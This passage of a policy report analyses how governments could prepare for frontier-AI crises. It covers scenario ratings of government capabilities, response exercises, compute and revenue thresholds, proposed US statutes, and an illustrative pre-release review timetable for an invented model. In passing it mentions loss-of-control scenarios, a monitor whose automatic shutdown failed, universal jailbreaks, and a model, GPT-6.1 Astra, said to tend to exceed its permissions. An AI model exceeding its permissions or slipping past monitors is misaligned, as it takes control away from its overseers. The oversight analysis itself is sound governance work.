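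Mengesha and colleagues adapt the method to AI. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 scenarios in all. They describe each government capability as an action paired with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" is the ability to restrict a model already in use.

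For each scenario, raters ask whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. A cautious government can use the completed grid to pick capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm, while a government concerned about the worst cases can look only at the scores for those cases.

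The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, so the numbers are illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that can stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32%. A government that practised only coordination might therefore respond quickly to most crises and still be unable to end them. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. OpenAI had a small failure of this kind in September, when its monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed.

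### Exercises

In a joint exercise, company staff and officials practice responding to an invented incident, often around a table in an afternoon. They find out who has the right phone number, where they disagree about who is in charge, and which steps need a signature that nobody can get at night.

A few related exercises have taken place, but none of them rehearsed withdrawing a frontier model. CISA held two in 2024 with AI companies and other agencies, and used the lessons in a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the pilot as an example of cooperation between rivals. Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the assessment.

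Other countries don't seem to be far ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the lack of cross-border exercises was among the clearest gaps. Some governments may hold exercises in secret, which the assessment would miss.

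A half-day exercise for eight people takes four person-days of staff time, which is little compared with what it can reveal. In June, four days passed between Amazon's warning and the first technical meeting on Fable 5. A rehearsal would probably have exposed that problem before a real product went offline.

### What should trigger a review

Any plan needs a rule for which models it covers. The table compares the main candidates.

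| Trigger | When officials can know | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training ends | easy to count and to forecast | misses efficient models |
| Test results | once there is a version to test | measures the danger itself | tests are costly and can miss abilities |
| Revenue | from company accounts | spares small firms | misses rich laboratories with nothing to sell |
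| Development spending | from company accounts | catches those laboratories | says little about a particular model |

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, but SB 53's definition would exclude them.

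If Anthropic counts operations as the laws do, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of its 2026 models fall outside California's definition. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and still need a published safety framework, if it had trained or started to train even one model above the threshold. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a safety report at release, would not cover its smaller models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could use the same gap to release smaller models without them.

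The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, since a model can be well under 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still above 10<sup>25</sup>. That advantage may not last, because the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers could then match a 10<sup>26</sup> model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about two years at the slowest rate, or less than seven months at the fastest.

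A threshold based on revenue can also miss developers of dangerous models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under that draft, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product could have trained a dangerous model without having to report to anyone.

Test results come closest to measuring what officials care about, and Executive Order 14409 uses them. But someone has to run the tests first, and the questions have to stay secret. It would work better to combine tests with limits on compute or spending. Companies above either limit would have to give notice, and the limits could be low because giving notice takes little work. A short set of tests would then identify the models that need a full review. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research,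 so it should remain a good way to identify which companies to watch, even if it doesn't reliably show which models are dangerous.

### The proposed statutes

The main American proposals differ most in whether officials could stop a release.

| Proposal | Models covered | Before release | Can officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | the most capable; no threshold given | CAISI evaluates the model within a set time | no |
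| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | advanced models | safety tests similar to those for aircraft | yes, and they could reverse a release |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | the company publishes its own safety report | only by emergency order |
| S. 2938 (2025) | above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | the company complies with an Energy Department testing programme | yes, if it doesn't comply |

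In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

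Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Launches come in clusters, so several reviews would tend to run late together, and all those models could be released untested. A developer might even choose a crowded week on purpose. OpenAI's reason for the default is also sound, since without one an understaffed office could hold up a product indefinitely by doing nothing. Khan suggests funding CAISI by the number of models it has to test, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension seems more practical, because even with more money CAISI couldn't find trained testers in the week it needed them.

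Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's. The plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Two days later, the government took Fable 5 off the market without any such process.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, bases developers' duties on compute, revenue and AI spending. Every developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would publish safety reports and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework, a yearly audit and three named contacts. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every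 six months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their best public models in less than three months, so a company could replace a model twice before the next regular report arrived. The bill partly deals with this by requiring an extra report within seven days when an assessor learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

The bill would require officials to consider better training methods when they review its compute threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but officials could only raise it. The emergency power also applies only to models above the threshold, so if Kaplan's figures are right, it might not cover some of Anthropic's most advanced models.

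That power is otherwise much better designed than the order against Fable 5. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. The order would have to give the reasons, a timetable and the criteria for lifting it, and could be limited to certain users or functions. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and no federal body could restrict a frontier model for catastrophic risk in any other way. Under these rules, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix. But its best argument, that eight other models could write the same exploit, might have counted for less. The bill excludes dangerous information that is already public, but doesn't count other AI models as a public source.

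The bill has other gaps, according to the commentary. It provides no money and gives the new office no power to demand documents, so officials would know only what companies chose to put in their reports. It would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and would not restore them if a court struck down the federal rules. Khan worries about a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them.

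None of these proposals was close to becoming law in September. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as pending in committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Republican Chip Roy had called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies and agencies that want a plan for 2027 will probably have to agree on one themselves.

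### A joint plan for one model: an illustration

Heron is an invented model, and every deadline and staff number below is an assumption. Suppose Heron will be its developer's best model, the developer will keep its weights private, and the developer, CAISI and CISA have all signed the plan. Day 0 is the public release. The schedule follows the wording of Executive Order 14409, with 30 days of government testing before any partner gets the model, and then adds two weeks for partners.

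| Day | Step | Responsible: company / government | Information passed | Staff: company / government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | notice | head of safety testing / CAISI contact for the company | release date, expected abilities, night-time contacts | 1 / 1 for two days |
| −60 | first look | test engineer / CAISI test lead | an early version and the company's own scores | 2 / 3 for a week |
| −44 | full review | head of safeguards / CAISI review lead | near-final version, with and without safeguards | 4 / 6 for 30 days |
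| −21 | drill | duty officer / duty officer | an invented jailbreak report, sent at night | 4 / 4 for half a day |
| −14 | partner stage | head of partner access / CISA official | list of partners, flaws they find | 3 / 2 for two weeks |
| −2 | decision | chief executive / CAISI director | written findings, list of late changes | 2 / 2 for a day |
| 0 to +30 | watch | duty officer / duty officer | jailbreaks, misuse, repairs | one on duty at all times / the same |
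| +30 | review of the plan | head of safety testing / CAISI contact | what went wrong and what the tests missed | 2 / 2 for two days |

The second table gives the decision rule for each step and what happens if time runs out.

| Day | Decision rule | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | CAISI reserves a full review if the company expects a new best model | no reply within a week: the reservation stands |
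| −60 | full review if Heron beats the last reviewed model on a short set of tests; otherwise a seven-day check | full review |
| −44 | a fault delays release if an ordinary user could exploit it to do serious harm that models already available can't do | one seven-day extension; after that, untested functions stay blocked |
| −21 | the company must tighten the right safeguard within two hours | the company repeats the drill alone before release |
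| −14 | any organisation that meets published criteria may join | no written objection within three working days: it joins |
| −2 | release if no such fault remains and the final version performs like the tested one | release with untested functions blocked |
| 0 to +30 | an agreed severity scale sets the response, from a repair within a week to a shutdown within an hour | the disputed function stays blocked for up to 72 hours while CAISI compares Heron with other models |
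| +30 | temporary blocks end unless CAISI renews them with written reasons | they end |

The rule for day −44 matters most. It is based on how much an ordinary user could gain compared with what other models already offer. It doesn't require safeguards that nobody can bypass, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 and no developer could meet that standard. Officials and Anthropic never settled the comparison with other models before Fable 5 went offline. Testers and engineers would still argue about what counts as serious harm, so the two sides should agree on a dozen worked examples when they sign.

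The fallback for a late review is a compromise between OpenAI's automatic release and an open-ended wait. If CAISI hasn't finished its hacking tests after the extension, the developer can launch Heron for writing, research and office work, but must block all requests to find or exploit software flaws. Both have a reason to finish on time, because the developer loses some customers under this fallback and CAISI loses some control. The block should be crude and broad, since it would depend on safeguards that CAISI hasn't fully tested. Blocking one topic also wouldn't prevent dangers that can arise in any kind of task. If Heron had a tendency to exceed its permissions, like GPT-6.1 Astra, the fallback could be to stop it from working unattended or using the internet.

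Britain's AISI could join the review on day −37, a week after CAISI, if the developer agrees. On release day the company and CAISI would publish the dates of government access, the version tested and a one-line result for each danger.

The government's part takes about 260 working days, more than a full year of work for one employee. The review takes 126 of those days and the watch takes 90, though one duty desk could handle the watch for every company. For busy months, the America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technical experts who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, and it suggests trying this first at the Pentagon. One reservist could work on several reviews, but CAISI would have to keep reservists off reviews of models made by their own employer or its rivals, which may rule out many of the best candidates.

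### Objections to the plan

Large companies could gain too much influence over a plan like this because they would supply the early scores, the engineers and much of the explanation of what the results mean. Khan warns that whoever designs the measurements decides in practice what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. CAISI should therefore write the tests, keep some of them secret and record every result that the company disputes. Khan also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for staff who move between companies and government. The workload is harder to deal with. The company's share is about 220 working days. OpenAI would hardly notice this, but a firm of 50 people would. Smaller developers could share a night-time duty desk, or go without one while they have few customers.

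The plan mostly avoids problems with competition law because each company deals only with the government. The legal risk returns when several companies need the same testers for their launches. If the companies agreed among themselves who would launch in which month, they could be accused of dividing up the market. CAISI should assign the dates and tell each company only its own. It should also run the comparisons with rival models itself and tell the company only whether those models can do the same thing. A joint pause would be much riskier, since competitors who agree to hold back products are restricting output. Felstead proposes legal protection for safety work, modelled on existing laws for sharing information and joint research, or at least clear guidance from the competition agencies.

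More people would handle an unreleased model, so leaks would become more likely. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping Heron on its own computers and logging every request that testers send. CISA needs to know which systems are vulnerable but rarely needs a working exploit. Even the release date is sensitive, because an official could use it to trade shares. The plan itself contains nothing an attacker could use, so the signatories could publish both tables.

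No agreement of this kind can bind a president. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days in 2026, and a secretary who wants to stop a model can still send an export letter the night before launch. A plan would make such a letter more awkward to send, because CAISI would already have written findings and AISI would have its own results. A plan could also fail if officials pressed CAISI to clear a favoured company's model. Publishing results would help outsiders notice such pressure, but only a statute such as the FRONTIER Act could limit what a secretary may do. Under that bill, the same secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security.

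The delay the plan causes depends on how many models get the full review. Of the 17 public launches counted from April to November, eight were among the most capable models. Giving those eight a full 30-day review and the other nine a seven-day check would take 303 days of testing, compared with 510 if every model got 30 days. Heron would still reach the public up to 44 days after it was nearly finished, although its developer would have spent some of that time on its own tests anyway. That is a long delay for a model that stays its developer's best for less than three months, and companies will accept it only if it protects them from something worse, such as a sudden withdrawal.

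Open-weight rivals are the hardest problem. The 30-day watch doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't block a function or switch the model off, and users can strip out the safeguards. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Under a version of the plan for open models, companies and officials would have to do all their work before day 0 and judge the model without its safeguards. Developers in China may not sign it. CAISI and AISI could still test those developers' models within about a week after they become available, as they did with Kimi K3, and use the results to warn defenders.

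Such a model would also lower the standard for Heron, because the day −44 rule allows anything that available models can already do. That is reasonable for any single release, since blocking Heron wouldn't protect anyone from an attacker who can download a model with the same ability. But each capable open model would lower the standard further, so over a year or two the least careful developer would set the limit for all the others.
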